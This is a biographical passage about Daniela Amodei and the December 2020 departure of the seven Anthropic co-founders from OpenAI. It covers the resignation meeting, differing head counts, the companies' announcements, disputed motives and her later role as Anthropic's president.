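The promise not to disparage each other also makes both sides' later statements harder to trust. A polite explanation from Daniela or Altman may be sincere, or it may be what the agreement required. Dario has been much less polite in private. In early 2026 he called OpenAI "mendacious" in a Slack post, and according to 龙 he has also called it and Altman "evil" on Anthropic's internal Slack.

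### The December 2020 staff meeting

The group resigned in December 2020 at a video meeting of OpenAI's whole staff. Altman opened with research news, as usual, then let Dario speak. Dario calmly announced that he and six others were leaving to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Staff filled the chat with shocked emojis and exclamation marks. People wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be.

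After Clark typed "I love you all", OpenAI removed the seven from the call, cut off their email and Slack accounts and remotely locked their laptops, and their screens went black. It was a cold way to treat colleagues, though companies often do this when people leave for a competitor. OpenAI had known for weeks that these seven might go.

A few hours later the seven held their first meeting as a new company, also by video. They had no computers, chips or data, but they raised a toast and laughed more than they had in months. Their first choice of name was Sparrow Systems, from a fable that opens the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to control one. Someone already owned the web address, so they chose Anthropic instead.

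### How many people left

Seven people resigned at the meeting: Daniela, Dario, Clark, Kaplan, Chris Olah, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. All seven became co-founders of Anthropic.

Other counts are higher. Hagey and Jin write that Dario, Daniela and "nearly a dozen other employees", about 13 people in all, had left within weeks of a memo Dario wrote near the end of his time there. Tech Brew (2026) reports that roughly 14 senior researchers left with the siblings. The counts probably differ mainly because they cover different periods. In the Stanford interview that McDowell published, Daniela said that seven people "originally left" and that a number of others joined them shortly afterwards. Seven is therefore the right count for the founders and for the day of the announcement, and 13 to 16 is a fair estimate for the whole group.

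Some accounts, including Cox's, date the departure to 2021, when the founders set up Anthropic. Some of the later recruits may not have left OpenAI until then.

### What the two companies announced

OpenAI announced in a short notice on 29 December that Dario was leaving and that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably do more research and less product development. Altman thanked him and said he looked forward to working with the new group. The notice did not mention Daniela, although she was a vice president and had led the exit negotiations.

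The notice also announced Mira Murati's promotion to senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman said that making AI safer was a key part of her new job. Murati therefore took over at least some of Daniela's responsibility for safety, as well as much of Dario's for research. She was one of the executives Daniela had clashed with.

Dario had asked for a safety team that could stop a product. OpenAI instead made the executive in charge of products responsible for safety too. Altman could argue that safety work has more effect when the people building products do it themselves. The danger is that someone who has to meet a launch date also decides whether the launch is safe.

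The notice named nobody to take over policy, which had lost both Daniela and Clark. Hao writes that OpenAI refilled its safety staff from the growing movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and that Anthropic also drew recruits from it.

Anthropic made its first big announcement in May 2021. The *‘Anthropic’ directory* kept by the writer Gwern Branwen lists it as "Anthropic Raises $124 Million to Build More Reliable, General AI Systems". The announcement named Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president, so her new position was public within five months of her leaving. It did not mention a quarrel with OpenAI.

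Both announcements are good evidence of who held which job but not of why anyone left, because each company was addressing the public and both had promised not to disparage the other. Dario was more candid in the memo, where he contrasted "market companies" such as OpenAI, which expected to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good companies", which would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

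### Why they left

Daniela has explained the departure mainly by describing what the founders wanted to build. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, she said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed closely about AI research and safety. At Stanford in 2026, she said the founders had been "running towards something, versus running away from something", and that it was easier to create what they had in mind in a new company.

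Later in the interview she came a little closer to criticism, saying the founders had been in an environment where they thought, "Ooh, it's not quite this." She did not say what was wrong with it. Her explanation has hardly changed in four years, but it is general enough to fit almost any reason for leaving.

There is good evidence that concern about safety was a real cause of the departures. Dario wrote about commercial pressure a year before he left, and he asked for a veto over releases. Hao reports that he and the other Anthropic founders fundamentally disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Fortune (2023) reported that several employees, many of them in AI safety, had left because of "cultural and strategic shifts" at OpenAI.

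The disagreement was mostly about how quickly to sell access to large AI models and who should be able to stop a release. Hao describes Dario's position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. The founders did not leave because they thought large models were too dangerous to build. Several had helped build GPT-3, and they left to build more models like it.

Distrust kept them from settling that disagreement inside OpenAI. Altman could have promised to be more careful, but by then Dario thought his promises were worthless. 龙 writes that Dario saw Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as reckless and hungry for power. One person who had spoken to Dario recalled that he believed OpenAI had a new crisis every day, and that Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours unless Dario lost his temper.

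Hagey and Jin put more weight on power and credit. In 2018 Dario was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He told people that Altman played down his contributions. When Dario became vice president of research the following year, Altman told the board that Dario would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario had agreed not to denigrate projects he did not believe in.

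According to 龙, some OpenAI employees take a similar view of both siblings, privately describing them as power-hungry virtue signallers and as hypocrites who warn about AI while speeding up the race to build it. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, makes much the same charge from outside the industry, calling the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality". OpenAI's employees are judging a competitor that became very successful, so their opinion is not neutral. OpenAI itself has said very little. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that both companies declined to comment when Reuters asked about the rivalry between their chief executives in 2026.

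These explanations are hard to separate, as the veto shows. If Dario was right that AGI could be catastrophic and that Altman could not be trusted with it, he needed the power to stop a release. Altman could see the same demand as an attempt to take over his company. Ambition and wounded pride probably made a compromise harder, but they do not explain why Dario asked for that particular power, or why he worried in 2019 that OpenAI would abandon its safety work.

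Daniela's reasons may have differed somewhat from her brother's. 龙 writes that she had also grown tired of OpenAI, and the evidence from the time is mostly about her quarrels with Brockman and Altman. The evidence that concern about safety motivated her comes from her job and from what she said later. She may well have cared about it just as much in 2020, but no email or memo of hers from that year is public, while several of Dario's are.

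### President of Anthropic

The founders imagined a laboratory of about 50 people and thought building AGI would cost around $10 billion. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Daniela said at Stanford that it took them a while to find the right legal form, because they expected to be a commercial business and wanted to "do this the right way".

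Daniela and Dario have the two top executive jobs, though Cox reports that all seven founders held about the same number of shares. Clark became head of policy and Olah led interpretability research, the same subjects they had worked on at OpenAI. Kaplan became chief science officer. Daniela's job at Anthropic was different from her last one at OpenAI, which had combined safety and policy.

Dario's role is more visible. According to 凤凰网, he holds an all-staff meeting twice a month and talks at length from a sprawling document about AI, politics, war and society. Employees call these meetings his "vision quest". One investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

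Daniela calls herself "a career manager" and says she spends most of her time with people. She told the Stanford audience about meeting with the heads of businesses that use Claude, and having to tell customers they could not yet have a powerful new model because Anthropic was not confident it was safe to release. Some of the people who report to her have done so for three or four years. She gives Claude their past performance reviews and their comments on her own work to look for recurring problems.

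The division between ideas and administration is not strict, since Daniela also speaks publicly about regulation, jobs and safety. But managing people is the clearest link between her work at OpenAI and at Anthropic. She said that she and Dario had managed the other five founders at OpenAI, so all seven already knew how to work together and criticise one another. She also said that she and Dario had been "fighting and getting over it for almost 40 years".

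Anthropic soon outgrew the founders' plan. It had about 160 employees in the summer of 2023 and 5,300 by November 2026, according to d'Ancona. 龙 quotes Daniela calling this growth a "success disaster" and worrying that Anthropic might accidentally make things worse, although 量子位 attributes the phrase to Clark. On 19 November 2026, she and Dario rang the Nasdaq opening bell as Anthropic went public, raising more than $81 billion.
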